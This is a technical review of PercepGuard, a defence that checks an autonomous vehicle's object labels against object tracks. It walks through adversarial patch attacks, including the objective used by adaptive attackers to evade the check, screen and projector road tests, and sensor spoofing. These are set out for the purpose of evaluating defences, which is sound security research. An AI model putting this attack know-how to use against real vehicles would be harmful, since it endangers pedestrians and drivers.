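Changing the threshold adjusts the balance between false alarms and missed attacks, whereas a hard comparison allows only one combination of the two. Man and colleagues tried 20 thresholds with Faster R-CNN and found a better trade-off than SCEME's. They call these results preliminary and kept the hard comparison as PercepGuard's default.

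Liu and colleagues go further and compare all the class probabilities from appearance, P, with all those from motion, Q. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, taken in both directions and added:

E = Σ (P − Q) × ln(P / Q)

The sum runs over the classes, and E is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The alarm threshold is 0.2, chosen to keep the false positive rate below 5%. For example, if appearance gives 90% for car and 10% for person, and motion gives 80% and 20%, E is 0.08 and there is no alarm. If motion instead gives 20% and 80%, E is 2.5, far above the threshold. If appearance gives 95% and 5% and motion gives 65% and 35%, E is 0.70, which also raises an alarm, although both favour "car". A divergence can therefore detect conflicts that a comparison of labels misses, but it requires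 the two sets of probabilities to express confidence on a similar scale.

Using fewer classes also avoids alarms over near-ties. Man and colleagues argue that coarse categories are enough for safety, because cars, buses and trucks behave alike and can all endanger pedestrians and cyclists. In the bus example, the probabilities of the vehicle classes add up to at least 98%, so a label of "bus" causes no alarm but a label of "person" still does.

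The argument works for attacks that cross from one category to another, such as car to person. The check can't detect a change within a category, such as a stop sign relabelled as a speed limit sign, even though the vehicle should respond to the two signs quite differently. The Carla model comes closest to a test of coarse classes, and its FPR was higher than that of the five-class BDD100K model. YOLOv3's difficulty with simulated images could explain the higher rate, so the comparison doesn't show whether merging classes helps.

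### How many frames are enough

Man and colleagues tested the track classifier on tracks of 2 to 20 frames and found that its accuracy on unattacked objects levelled off at four or five frames. They conclude that PercepGuard needs as few as five frames, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second.

The number of frames comes from the experiment, but the time depends on an assumption that does not match the data. The same paper describes both of its datasets as having five frames per second. Yu and colleagues explain the discrepancy for BDD100K: drivers recorded the videos at 30 frames per second, but annotators labelled the tracking portion at only five, or about 200 frames per 40-second video. The training boxes were therefore 0.2 seconds apart, and the test boxes were too, because Man and colleagues matched them to the annotators' boxes. Five consecutive boxes therefore span 0.8 seconds.

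The example of the person standing 3 m to the side of the road shows how much this matters. The ego vehicle is again travelling at 15 m/s and starts 40 m away from the person.

| | At the start | After 0.17 seconds | After 0.8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 40 | 37.5 | 28 |
| Box height (pixels) | 42.5 | 45.3 | 60.7 |
| Box width (pixels) | 17.4 | 18.6 | 24.9 |
| Offset from centre (pixels) | 75 | 80 | 107 |

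Ordinary detection errors can be as large as the changes over 0.17 seconds. A box that is 4 pixels too short but otherwise perfect still has an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.9 with the true box, which counts as a very good detection. In 0.8 seconds, the box grows 18 pixels taller and moves 32 pixels outwards. These changes are much harder to mistake for detection errors.

Five frames at 30 frames per second might still reveal a simple change of label, because the shape of the box is visible from the first frame. They would show little motion, however, so such a fast check would rely heavily on shape, which fails as a cue when something blocks the view. The BDD100K results support a minimum of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 seconds for the track classifier to use the combination of shape and motion it learned.

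The difference matters for a newly detected object because the ego vehicle travels 12 m in 0.8 seconds. The tracker configuration that Jia and colleagues cite confirms an object after 0.2 seconds of steady detection, so the planning software could be responding to a false class for more than half a second before the check gives its first result.

Running the trained classifier on every frame of a 30-frames-per-second camera would not remove the delay, and it could introduce errors. The input boxes have no timestamps, so the classifier cannot account for the shorter interval between frames. A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s advances 0.5 m per frame at 30 frames per second, but at the five frames per second used in training, the same advance corresponds to a speed of only 2.5 m/s. The roadside person would therefore produce the same sequence of boxes as a person whom the vehicle approaches at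 that lower speed, and people and cars are hardest to tell apart by motion in slow scenes.

A vehicle could give the track classifier only every sixth frame, which would restore the spacing between frames but also bring back the 0.8-second wait. Retraining the classifier on boxes from every frame would match the camera's frame rate, but the short time span would still limit the evidence from motion. Liu and colleagues instead multiply the change in an object's position between frames by the frame rate. This gives the object's speed, which can be compared across tracks recorded at different rates.

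## Tests against attackers who do not know of the check

An attacker who does not know of the check has no reason to disturb the boxes. The track classifier then receives almost the same track as it would without the attack, and should output the same class. Man and colleagues tested this first on recorded video and then on the road.

### Patches added to recorded video

For the simulated tests, Man and colleagues computed adversarial patches to make YOLOv3 label cars in BDD100K videos as "person". They digitally added square patches, 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, to images of 416 × 416 pixels. The largest patch fills only 2% of the image but can completely cover most of the dataset's cars when seen from behind.

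The simulated attacker knows YOLOv3's parameters and can use a different pattern in every frame, which a screen allows and a sticker does not. An optimiser looks for the patterns that minimise

size of the change + 100 × L

where L measures how far the attack is from succeeding. For each frame, the optimiser takes the confidence of the most likely class other than "person" and subtracts the confidence of "person". L is the largest of these differences. For example, suppose "person" scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in three frames, and the best other class scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The differences are −0.5, −0.3 and 0.1, so L is 0.1 and the attack fails because of the last frame. Man and colleagues count a car as misclassified only if L is zero or less, which requires success in every frame. (An adaptive attacker adds a term for fooling the track classifier as well.)

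| Measure | Patch of 20 × 20 pixels | Patch of 40 × 40 pixels | Patch of 60 × 60 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification rate | 83.47% | 89.41% | 92.94% |
| TPR | 99.63% | 100% | 100% |
| ASR | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |

These attacks would nearly always work without the check. With the check, about 3 of every 1,000 targeted cars pass it labeled as "persons" when the patch is small, and none do when the patch is larger.

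The TPRs are higher than the track classifier's 95% accuracy on unattacked tracks because any answer except "person" triggers an alarm in this attack. If the classifier mistakes the car's track for a truck's, it still exposes the false label, although the same mistake would cause a false alarm if there were no attack. The TPR therefore depends only on how often the classifier mistakes a car's track for a person's, and the difference in shape makes that rare. The result would probably not hold for classes with similar tracks, such as bus and truck. Man and colleagues chose car-to-person as a representative, severe case and report no simulated tests of other pairs.

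### From simulated training data to real video

The check did worse when Man and colleagues trained the track classifier only on simulated tracks from Carla and tested it on BDD100K. Only 83% of unattacked tracks passed, which is the 17% FPR mentioned earlier. With 20 × 20 pixel patches, the TPR was 92% against unaware attackers and 87% against adaptive ones.

An unaware attacker ignores the track classifier, so the misclassification rate should stay at 83.47%. The ASR is then 0.8347 × (1 − 0.92) = 6.7%, or about 67 cars in 1,000 instead of 3. Simulated training made the check less accurate in both directions. This matters for the road tests because Man and colleagues also used a Carla-trained classifier there, this time with the ego vehicle's speed as context data.

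### The road tests

Man and colleagues mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a pickup truck and followed it in a second vehicle with a dashboard camera. In other runs, they replaced the screen with a small projector on the second vehicle's dashboard. Experienced drivers operated both vehicles, neither of which had self-driving software. The team analysed the recordings afterwards, so the tests cover perception but not braking.

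They recorded 45 videos in a campus parking garage, by day and at night, and on a campus street, only at night because daylight would have overwhelmed both devices. They chose quiet times and streets with speed limits of 25 miles per hour (11 m/s) or less. The camera stamped its GPS speed on each frame, and they copied this speed into the classifier's input by hand. They counted an attack as effective if the false class lasted for three consecutive frames.

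The simplest attack used ordinary pictures of people and stop signs and required no knowledge of the detector. In the table, the recognition rate is the share of attempts in which YOLOv3 recognised the picture as the attacker intended. The last column is an estimate, explained below.

| Picture | Device | Recognition rate | TPR | ASR | Smallest counts that fit the recognition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
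| People | Screen | 63.2% | 83.3% | 10.6% | 12 of 19 |
| People | Projector | 58.8% | 100% | 0% | 10 of 17 |
| Stop signs | Screen | 40.0% | 100% | 0% | 2 of 5 |
| Stop signs | Projector | 20.0% | 100% | 0% | 1 of 5 |

The projector did worse partly because the driver also had to refocus it whenever the distance between the vehicles changed. Man and colleagues suggest that the stop signs did worse than the people because the pictures of the signs showed no pole, and YOLOv3 may rely on an object's surroundings.

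The second attack used computed patches to change the label "truck" to "person". The team first drove the route without the screen, at following distances of one to ten metres, and computed patches from the camera frames from that drive. Because the camera and the displays distorted colours, they doubled the strength of red and green and halved the strength of blue. They then drove around the same area while displaying the patches. The patches were 20 × 20 pixels, about the size of a 40-inch screen seen from five metres, so the road tests correspond to the smallest patch in the simulated tests.

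| Attacker | Device | Misclassification rate | TPR | ASR | Smallest counts that fit the misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Screen | 52.2% | 100% | 0% | 12 of 23 |
| Unaware | Projector | 27.3% | 100% | 0% | 3 of 11 |
| Adaptive | Screen | 45.5% | 100% | 0% | 5 of 11 |
| Adaptive | Projector | 20.0% | 100% | 0% | 1 of 5 |

The patches fooled the detector much less often than in simulation, where patches of the same size succeeded 83% of the time. The check flagged every successful attack. Man and colleagues attribute this partly to physical noise, which made the boxes jump around more than in simulation. These jumps especially hinder an adaptive attacker, who needs precise control of the boxes.

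Across all the road tests, the check flagged 43 of 45 attacks, or 96%. Both misses came from pictures of people on the screen at 2 miles per hour. In Man and colleagues' example of this attack, YOLOv3 detected the truck and the pictured person as separate objects. The box around the picture would then have had a person's shape, so only its motion could have revealed the attack. At 2 miles per hour, someone walking ahead of the ego vehicle would leave the same track.

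Man and colleagues acknowledge that YOLOv3 detected these pictures as new objects, so they are closer to object creation than to misclassification. They are harder for the check in one respect, because they lack the wide box that a relabelled truck keeps.

### What 45 attacks can show

Man and colleagues published percentages without the counts behind them, but we can work out some of the counts. Two misses at a TPR of 83.3% mean that 12 attacks fooled the detector, and 12 is 63.2% of 19 attempts. The last column of each table gives the smallest whole numbers that produce the published rate. These add up to 46 successes in 96 attempts, one more success than the 45 reported, so the true counts are probably close to these minimums.

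If so, the perfect result against adaptive patches on the road rests on about six attacks. A check that caught only 70% of such attacks would still catch all six about 12% of the time. The overall result of 43 out of 45 rests on more attacks, but even if they were independent, it would be compatible with a true detection rate from about 85% to 99.5%. The attacks shared vehicles, a camera and a few locations, so they were not fully independent and the real uncertainty is larger.

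A more serious gap is that Man and colleagues give no false positive rate for the road. Every attack tried to make the detector report a truck as a person or a stop sign, so a track classifier that always answered "vehicle" would have caught all 45 attacks, but it would also have raised an alarm for every real pedestrian. The classifier missed two attacks, so it did not always answer "vehicle", but the tests did not measure how often it would have accepted real people. The 17% false positive rate on BDD100K, for a classifier also trained on Carla data, is a reason for concern, although that test did not use the vehicle's speed.

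The low speeds in these tests made it harder to check classes against tracks, because slow vehicles move more like pedestrians, so the motion cue should work better on a highway. Following distances of ten metres or less made it easier, because the boxes are large and small placement errors matter less. Darkness favours a screen or projector, whose image sunlight would wash out, but it may also have made the detector's boxes less steady. The tests did not cover printed patches in daylight or the highway case that motivates the defence.

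The road tests show that a moving vehicle can carry out these attacks with ordinary equipment, and that a classifier trained in simulation can catch most of them at close range. The tests are too small to estimate the miss rate reliably.

### Three earlier consistency checks

Three defences that predate PercepGuard also look for contradictions in a vision system's output. One compares successive frames, another the layers of a neural network, and the third an object with its surroundings.

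*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses optical flow, an estimate of how each part of an image moves between frames. It shifts the pixels of an earlier frame along this flow to create a "pseudo frame" that predicts the current one, then runs the detector on both the pseudo frame and the current frame. The two outputs should agree in an ordinary video, but fine noise computed for one frame usually does not have the same effect in the pseudo frame. The method detected more than 95% of attacked frames and took between 0.03 and 0.4 seconds.

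For object detection, AdvIT matches each box in the pseudo frame with the box in the real frame that overlaps it most, then averages the IoU of these pairs. A low average suggests an attack. The supplement by Xiao and colleagues specifies that this comparison ignores class labels. An attack that changed "car" to "person" but left the box unchanged would therefore keep the average high, and AdvIT would miss it.

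AdvIT also assumes faint noise, and its performance fell as the noise grew stronger. Xiao and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked frame looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With one earlier frame for comparison, the AUC for object detection fell from 0.983 to 0.835 as the permitted change rose from 2 to 32 brightness levels out of 255. With five earlier frames, it fell only from 0.999 to about 0.95.

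A physical patch stays on the car from frame to frame, so the optical flow carries it into AdvIT's pseudo frame, where it can fool the detector again. Man and colleagues raise this objection but did not test it.

*NIC* (Neural-network Invariant Checking; Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) protects image classifiers, which assign one class to a whole image, by examining activations inside the neural network. It learns from unattacked images which activation values are normal in each layer and how the pattern in one layer normally leads to the next. To make the second task manageable, it attaches a small classifier to each layer and records the class this classifier predicts from the layer's features.

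In one example, the network must distinguish birds, bats and dogs. A change from "bat" at an early layer to "bird" at the next would be plausible, since both animals have wings, but a change from "dog" to "bird" would be suspicious. NIC combines the evidence from all layers into one decision. Across 11 kinds of attack, it detected more than 90% of attacked images. The FPR was below 4% in most cases and below 15% on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs. Like PercepGuard, NIC can be trained without examples of attacks.

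*Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) introduced SCEME, which checks whether an object fits the rest of the scene. A stop sign, for instance, often stands near a stop line, a pedestrian crossing and a street nameplate. If an attacker makes the detector call it a speed limit sign, those surroundings no longer fit the label. Man and colleagues also fed SCEME's features to a track classifier.

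SCEME works with Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies each one. For each region, SCEME builds a context profile, a long list of numbers that combines the region's appearance with four kinds of context: other regions on the same object, other objects, the background, and the scene as a whole.

For each class, SCEME has an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The autoencoder for "speed limit sign" learns only from profiles of regions with that label, so it should reconstruct such profiles well but do poorly on the profile of a relabelled stop sign. SCEME raises an alarm if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

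SCEME reached an AUC of 0.973 on PASCAL VOC and 0.989 on MS COCO, both photographic datasets, against misclassification attacks with simulated stickers. Li and colleagues also tested it on 1,000 attacked stop signs from MS COCO that Faster R-CNN had misclassified. The table compares the share SCEME caught with the share caught by a version that used only the regions' own features.

| FPR | SCEME | Region features only |
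|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54% | 33% |
| 1% | 74% | 64% |
| 5% | 89% | 83% |
| 10% | 93% | 91% |

Explicit context helps most when few false alarms are acceptable. It could also help detect swaps between stop signs and speed limit signs. A track cannot distinguish these signs because both stand still beside the road. This experiment did not test such swaps because MS COCO has no speed limit class.

### What a single frame leaves out

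NIC and SCEME check each frame separately. Man and colleagues illustrate this limitation with an object labelled "person" in the middle of the image. The object could be a pedestrian crossing in front of the waiting ego vehicle, or a car ahead that an attacker has relabelled. A person and a car both belong on a road among other vehicles, so the scene in one frame fits both explanations.

A sequence of frames can distinguish a pedestrian from a car. With the camera from the earlier examples, a pedestrian 20 m ahead who crosses at 1.3 m/s moves 65 pixels sideways in one second. A car that stays 20 m ahead in the same lane hardly moves in the image. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 40 miles per hour (18 m/s), an object that stays in the middle of the image is almost certainly another vehicle.

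A car's box is so much wider than a pedestrian's that one frame is often enough to reveal a car misclassified as a pedestrian, if the car is fully visible and the attacker has left its box intact. The check must follow the object over time when the shape of the box is misleading, which happens when a van hides most of the car or when, as in the road tests, the box surrounds a picture of a person.

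### The head-to-head comparison

To compare the three defences, Man and colleagues had to turn NIC's and SCEME's frame-by-frame results into one decision per object. They tried two rules, one based on the share of frames the defence flags and the other on the longest unbroken run of flagged frames. They varied the threshold for each rule and plotted TPR against FPR.

NIC does not work with object detectors, so it needed further adaptation. Man and colleagues cut the objects out of BDD100K frames, trained two image classifiers on the cut-outs, and trained NIC on each classifier. They tested it on about 9,000 objects with adversarial patches and 7,000 with ordinary pictures placed over them.

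PercepGuard did better than NIC in every case, but the test design put NIC at a disadvantage because the attacks targeted an object detector while NIC monitored a different network. A patch that fools YOLOv3 does not necessarily cause anything unusual inside another classifier. The comparison therefore shows that NIC is a poor fit for this task, but gives little evidence of how a version built for object detectors would perform.

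NIC fails on ordinary pictures because a photograph of a person produces the normal internal pattern for "person", which leaves nothing unusual to detect. The check on tracks does not have this weakness, because a photograph on the back of a truck still moves with the truck.

The comparison with SCEME is fairer because both defences used Faster R-CNN and were tested against attacks on it. Man and colleagues altered the pixels of cars in each frame until Faster R-CNN labelled them "person". They trained SCEME's autoencoders on about 8,000 unattacked profiles per class. They set its error threshold using both unattacked and attacked test profiles, which gave SCEME information that a defender would not normally have.

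SCEME performed much better than NIC, and the share of flagged frames worked better than the longest run. PercepGuard reached a TPR of 98% at an FPR of 5%, close to its results with YOLOv3, and with the soft comparison it had a better trade-off than SCEME. (The rerun on nuScenes in *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* gave PercepGuard a much higher FPR.)

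As the number of objects in view rose from one to five, SCEME's AUC first fell and then recovered, much as Li and colleagues had found. They suggest that a few extra objects make each one smaller without adding much context, while many add enough context to help. PercepGuard's TPR stayed above 98% and its FPR around 5% throughout, because it needs only the track of a single object.

This is good evidence that tracks are a better basis than scene context for detecting cars relabelled as people, but it doesn't show that PercepGuard is better than SCEME in general. PercepGuard's designers ran the comparison themselves, on two classes with very different tracks. A swap between two kinds of road sign would favour SCEME.

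### Scene features over time

A defence can also use both sources of evidence. One version of PercepGuard takes SCEME's features as input instead of boxes. It was trained on four-fifths of a set of 10,000 five-frame sequences, and the rest were held back for testing. It detected about 196 of 200 attacked sequences, a TPR of 98%.

For this attack, the richer description reduced the FPR to the 3% reported earlier, but the TPR is the same as with boxes alone.

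Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of features. Man and colleagues used only the part of the context profile that describes the region itself, which SCEME has already updated with information from the scene. The other parts record how SCEME made that update. When they used one of those parts instead, or joined all the parts together, accuracy fell below 40%. The joined version still contained the features that had worked alone, but the network failed to learn to use them, so adding inputs can make a track classifier worse.

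## Attackers who know of the check, and the use of vehicle speed

An adaptive attacker, who knows of the check, has to fool two neural networks with one pattern. The pattern must make both the detector and the track classifier label the car "person". Because the track classifier receives only the detector's boxes, the pattern must also change where the detector draws them.

### One objective with three terms

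To simulate this attacker, Man and colleagues added a third term to the objective of the unaware attack. The optimiser now minimises

size of the change + 100 × L + 100 × S

As before, L measures how far the detector is from outputting "person" in the least successful frame. S measures how far the track classifier is from outputting "person". It is the highest probability the track classifier gives to any other class, minus the probability it gives to "person". If the track classifier gives "car" 78% and "person" 5%, S is 0.73. If a narrower box changes these to 40% and 55%, S is −0.15. The attack gets past the check only if both L and S are zero or less.

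The first term keeps the pattern faint, which makes it easier to display, but the weights of 100 give this term a low priority. A failed attack in this simulation means only that the optimiser found no suitable pattern before it stopped, so a better search might succeed somewhat more often.

The simulation is in one respect easier for the attacker than a moving vehicle would be, because the formula computes S only once, for the whole track. On the road, PercepGuard would compare the two classes after every new box from the fifth onwards, so the attacker would have to keep S at or below zero at every comparison.

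### Why the two goals conflict

The attacker has to achieve both goals with the same pixels, and a change that helps with one may hinder the other. A pattern that raises the detector's score for "person" can leave the box wide because the car's outline is still visible, while a pattern that narrows the box might lower that score. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* describes the same dilemma for attackers of its own defence, although adaptive attacks still cut the share of attacked objects that the defence relabelled correctly from 92.1% to 72.4%.

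The results on BDD100K show this conflict. With a patch of the same size, the adaptive attacker changed the detector's predicted class less often than the unaware attacker did.

| Measure | Patch of 20 × 20 pixels | Patch of 40 × 40 pixels | Patch of 60 × 60 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification rate, unaware attacker | 83.47% | 89.41% | 92.94% |
| Misclassification rate, adaptive attacker | 73.25% | 80.49% | 87.60% |
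| TPR, adaptive attacker | 98.74% | 90.33% | 85.67% |
| ASR, adaptive attacker | 0.92% | 7.78% | 12.55% |

Trying to evade the check lowers the misclassification rate by about 10 percentage points with the smallest patch but only about 5 with the largest, because more pixels leave more room to both cause misclassification and evade the check. The TPR is also lower with the largest patch, so the ASR is almost fourteen times as high as with the smallest. Attackers unaware of the check gained no such advantage from larger patches, since the check caught all of their attacks at the two larger sizes.

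Man and colleagues consider attacks with the largest patch impractical, but at an attack success rate of 12.55%, about 125 of every 1,000 targeted cars would pass the check as people.

### Shape is easier to change than position

A patch must be on the target, which limits how it can change the box. The car 20 m ahead in the earlier examples has a box 90 pixels wide and 75 high. A person's box of the same height would be about 31 pixels wide and fit inside the car's outline, so a pattern on the car could lead the detector to draw a narrower box there.

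Moving the box is much harder. A box 31 pixels wide can shift by only about 30 pixels to either side before it leaves the car. A person at the same distance but 3 m to the side, on the pavement, would appear 150 pixels from the middle of the image. That person's box would also grow and drift outwards as the ego vehicle approached, while the car's box stays where it is.

The adaptive attacker therefore tends to leave the car's position and motion alone and change only the shape of its box. Man and colleagues show this in a BDD100K video of a car in the middle of the frame. The unaware attack changes the label to "person" but leaves the box wide, and the check raises an alarm. The adaptive attack also makes the box narrow and upright, and the check accepts it. The adaptive attack works when a real person could move the same way in the image, as in the earlier example of a turning vehicle.

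If the patch's location limits the attacker, removing that limit should make the check much weaker. Man and colleagues tested this by simulating a powerful projector that could alter everything in the scene except the sky, or more than half of the image. On BDD100K, the misclassification rate was 88.08%, hardly higher than with the largest patch, because pixels away from the car have little effect on its class. But the TPR fell from 85.67% to 42.35%, because the attacker could now shift the boxes as well as reshape them.

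The attack success rate (ASR) for this test is 0.8808 × (1 − 0.4235) = 50.8% by Man and colleagues' formula, not the 62.7% they published. About half of the targeted cars would still pass as people, so the check that uses only boxes offers limited protection against an attacker who can alter most of the scene.

### How far the boxes must change

In a separate experiment, Man and colleagues left out the image and the detector and directly altered the boxes in 181 tracks of ten boxes each. They looked for the smallest change that would make the track classifier switch to a chosen class, measured by the IoU between the original and altered boxes. A lower IoU means a larger change.

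For more than 87% of the tracks, the class changed only when the IoU fell to 0.5 or below. For the car 20 m ahead, halving the box's width from 90 to 45 pixels, or moving it sideways by 30 pixels, gives an IoU of 0.5. Narrowing it to a person's 31 pixels gives 0.34. Small errors in the detector's boxes are therefore unlikely to change the class, and an attacker cannot succeed with barely noticeable changes to most tracks.

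The remaining tracks, up to 23 of the 181, changed class with smaller alterations. Some of these were probably already close to the boundary between two classes. The experiment did not test whether a patch could cause the required change, but the results with patches show that it sometimes can. With the largest patch, about one in seven of the cars labelled "person" also had a track that the classifier accepted as a person's.

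A later test by other researchers, Xie and colleagues, was much less favourable to the check. In their attacks on person-following drones, PercepGuard's classifier flagged 60.7% of the attacks that ignored the check, but only 2.8% of those adapted to it. Across the four trackers they tested, it flagged 0% to 4.9% of adapted attacks, close to its false-alarm rate on unattacked videos.

This attack aimed to make the tracker draw too small a box, so that the drone would fly too close to the person, rather than to cause a misclassification. The object was a person, and a small box can keep a person's proportions, so shrinking the box did not conflict with passing the check in the way that relabelling a car "person" does. The adapted attack was slightly less effective on two of the trackers and more effective on the other two. The result shows how little the check can contribute when the attacker's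 goal is compatible with a plausible track, but it does not give a miss rate for cars.

### Adding speed to the track

The track of a car that keeps pace with the ego vehicle differs from that of a person standing in front of a stopped ego vehicle only in the shape of the bounding box, so an attacker can make one pass for the other by reshaping the box. Man and colleagues use context data, such as the ego vehicle's speed, to tell these cases apart.

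They distinguish two kinds. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and radar measure other objects relative to the ego vehicle, as the camera does. Other sources describe the ego vehicle itself or its surroundings, including speed sensors, GPS, motion sensors and maps with speed limits. Combining the two kinds gives an object's actual speed over the ground:

object's velocity = ego vehicle's velocity + object's relative velocity

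The experiments use one measurement of each kind. The ego vehicle's velocity comes from its speed sensors, and the object's relative velocity comes from lidar or radar. Each velocity has three components, one for each direction in space. Together with the four numbers that describe a box, this gives the track classifier ten numbers per frame:

u = (x, y, h, w, e₁, e₂, e₃, r₁, r₂, r₃)

where e is the ego vehicle's velocity and r is the object's relative velocity. The rest of the method is unchanged. Nobody programs the sum above or a maximum speed for pedestrians into the network, which has to learn from examples which speeds go with which boxes.

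These examples come from the Carla data. Man and colleagues added random errors to the simulator's exact speeds to imitate imperfect sensors. The errors had a standard deviation of about 1 mph, and the speeds ranged from 0 to 60 mph.

### Two cars at 30 mph

Suppose the ego vehicle is following a car 20 m ahead, with both travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s). An adaptive attacker makes the detector label the car "person" and narrows the car's box to a person's proportions. The table compares the result with a real person standing in the lane, 22.7 m away, whose box is the same height at the start.

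| Object | Box at the start (width × height, pixels) | After 0.4 seconds | After 0.8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead, no attack | 90 × 75 | 90 × 75 | 90 × 75 |
| Car ahead, box narrowed by the attacker | 31 × 75 | 31 × 75 | 31 × 75 |
| Person standing in the lane | 31 × 75 | 40 × 98 | 58 × 142 |

Without the vehicle's speed, the second row looks like a person standing in front of a stopped vehicle, so the check raises no alarm. At 30 mph, though, a standing person's box would nearly double in height within 0.8 seconds. A box that stays the same size must belong to something also moving at 30 mph, which is faster than any sprinter. Given the speed, the track classifier can label the track "car" even though the box is narrow.

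To evade this version of the check, the attacker would have to make the detector draw a box 142 pixels high around a car that is 75 pixels high, or falsify the speed reading.

The benefit depends on how fast traffic is moving. At walking pace, as in the two misses in the road tests, a person ahead of the ego vehicle could produce the same movement and speeds as a car, so the attacker again needs to change only the shape.

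Speed is also likely to help less when the attacker relabels a person as a car, because a car can stand still but a person cannot move at 30 mph. If the attacker widened the box of a person standing at the roadside, its growth and the measured speeds would fit a parked car. Man and colleagues tested only the change from car to person, so their results do not show how well context data would protect pedestrians from this attack.

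### Attacks on several sensors at once

If the check uses context data, an attacker can also falsify that data. Man and colleagues simulated attackers who control the camera image through a patch of 60 × 60 pixels and can also alter the readings of other sensors. These attackers know every system's parameters and can synchronise the separate attacks exactly.

| Sensors under attack | Misclassification rate | TPR | ASR |
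|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 88.76% | 99.35% | 0.6% |
| Camera and lidar | 89.90% | 97.88% | 1.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 90.47% | 85.26% | 13.33% |
| Camera, speed sensor and lidar | 90.85% | 72.74% | 24.76% |

An attacker who controls only the camera almost always fails. Controlling the lidar as well makes little difference, but controlling the speed sensor raises the ASR from 0.6% to 13.33%. Each of these sensors supplies three of the ten numbers, so the number of inputs controlled does not explain the difference.

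Relative velocity matters less because the growth of the boxes already shows how fast the gap to an object is closing. A falsified lidar reading would be inconsistent with the boxes. The boxes don't show the ego vehicle's speed, so a false value from the speed sensor is harder to expose.

In the example of the two cars, suppose the attacker narrows the box and makes the lidar report that the object is approaching at 30 mph, as a standing person would. The box should then grow, but it doesn't. If the attacker instead makes the speed sensor report zero, the narrow box, its constant size and the true relative velocity of zero all fit a person standing in front of a stopped vehicle.

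Lidar still has some value as a backup when the speed sensor is under attack. Losing the lidar as well then lowers the TPR by a further 12.5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points when the speed sensor is intact. A likely reason is that real traffic rarely keeps a constant gap, so a true relative velocity still limits which false speeds the attacker can use.

### Why more data can make the check weaker

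When the attacker controls all three sensors, the check's TPR is 72.74%, lower than the 85.67% it achieved on BDD100K without any context. Man and colleagues attribute this to the network's larger capacity, since larger models can be more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. The network's size hardly supports this explanation, because going from four inputs to ten only increases an LSTM with 50 memory units from about 11,000 parameters to about 12,000.

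A simpler explanation is that the attacker now controls more of the input. A patch can change the four box numbers only by influencing the detector, and the car's outline limits how much they can change. An attacker who controls the speed sensor and the lidar can choose the other six numbers much more freely. Context data strengthen the check while their source is trustworthy, but they give an attacker who controls that source more ways to mislead the classifier.

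Part of the gap could also reflect differences in the data or the classes. The 85.67% comes from real videos and a five-class classifier, while the 72.74% comes from simulated videos and a three-class classifier.

The same problem affects the main result in favour of context data. Man and colleagues say that adding the two velocities raised the TPR from about 86% to 99%, but the first figure is for BDD100K and the second is for Carla. They do not report how a classifier with boxes alone performed against adaptive attackers on Carla. It might have exceeded 86%, because it would only have had to tell apart vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs.

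Better evidence for the value of speed comes from within the Carla results. The drop from 99.35% to 85.26% when the attacker also controls the speed sensor shows that the classifier relies heavily on that input. The test in which the attacker can alter most of the scene points the same way. There the TPR was 96.91% on Carla with context, compared with 42.35% on BDD100K without it. So large a gap is unlikely to come only from the difference between the datasets. (The printed ASR for the Carla test, 1.9%, is also inconsistent with the formula, which gives 2.8%.)

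### The headline figures

The summary of PercepGuard's results gives a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 99% against adaptive attacks. For the largest patches, the two rates come from different versions of the check.

| Version of the check | FPR | TPR against adaptive attacks with 60 × 60 pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, boxes only | 5% | 85.7% |
| Carla, boxes and both velocities | About 8% | 99.4% |

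In 1,000 unattacked tracks, the first version would raise about 50 false alarms and the second about 80. Man and colleagues blame the higher rate on YOLOv3's difficulty with simulated images, so a version that uses context and is trained on real videos might achieve both headline figures, but they did not train one. The two figures occur together on BDD100K for the smallest patches, where the TPR was 98.7%, although these are the easiest adaptive attacks to detect.

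### What evasion would cost

The road tests against adaptive attackers used only the smallest patch size, and evasion rarely works at that size even in simulation. Man and colleagues estimated what equipment the more successful attacks would need.

The estimate for a screen depends on its apparent size. A 40-inch screen five metres away fills about 20 × 20 pixels, so filling 60 × 60 pixels from the same distance requires a screen of about 120 inches. Outdoor screens of 50, 55 and 75 inches cost roughly $3,200, $3,800 and $10,000, and extending this trend gives about $40,000 for 120 inches. This figure is rough because it extrapolates well beyond the three known prices. A 120-inch screen would also be too wide for most cars. In the simulation, the attacker who filled 60 × 60 pixels still failed about seven times out of eight.

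For a projector, the required light output is proportional to three things: the change in brightness the attacker wants, the light already falling on the scene, and the square of the distance. At night, with 30 lux of ambient light, a $180 projector with 300 lumens could change pixels by 10% of their full range from two metres away. Evading the check typically required a change of 100%. From three metres, that takes

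300 × 10 × (3 / 2)² = 6,750 lumens

Man and colleagues therefore suggest a 9,000-lumen projector, at about $13,000.

Their estimate of the projector brightness needed in daytime is far too low. They suggest a 75,000-lumen projector, which they found used for $375,000. They put daylight at 40,000 lux, about 1,300 times the night-time level. By their own rule, the attack from three metres would then take about 9 million lumens, 120 times the output of that projector. Evading the check with a projector in full daylight is therefore closer to impossible than to just expensive.

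These estimates cover only screens and projectors. A large printed pattern would cost far less, but it could not change from frame to frame as the simulated patches did. Man and colleagues did not test whether a fixed pattern could control both the class and the boxes over a whole track.

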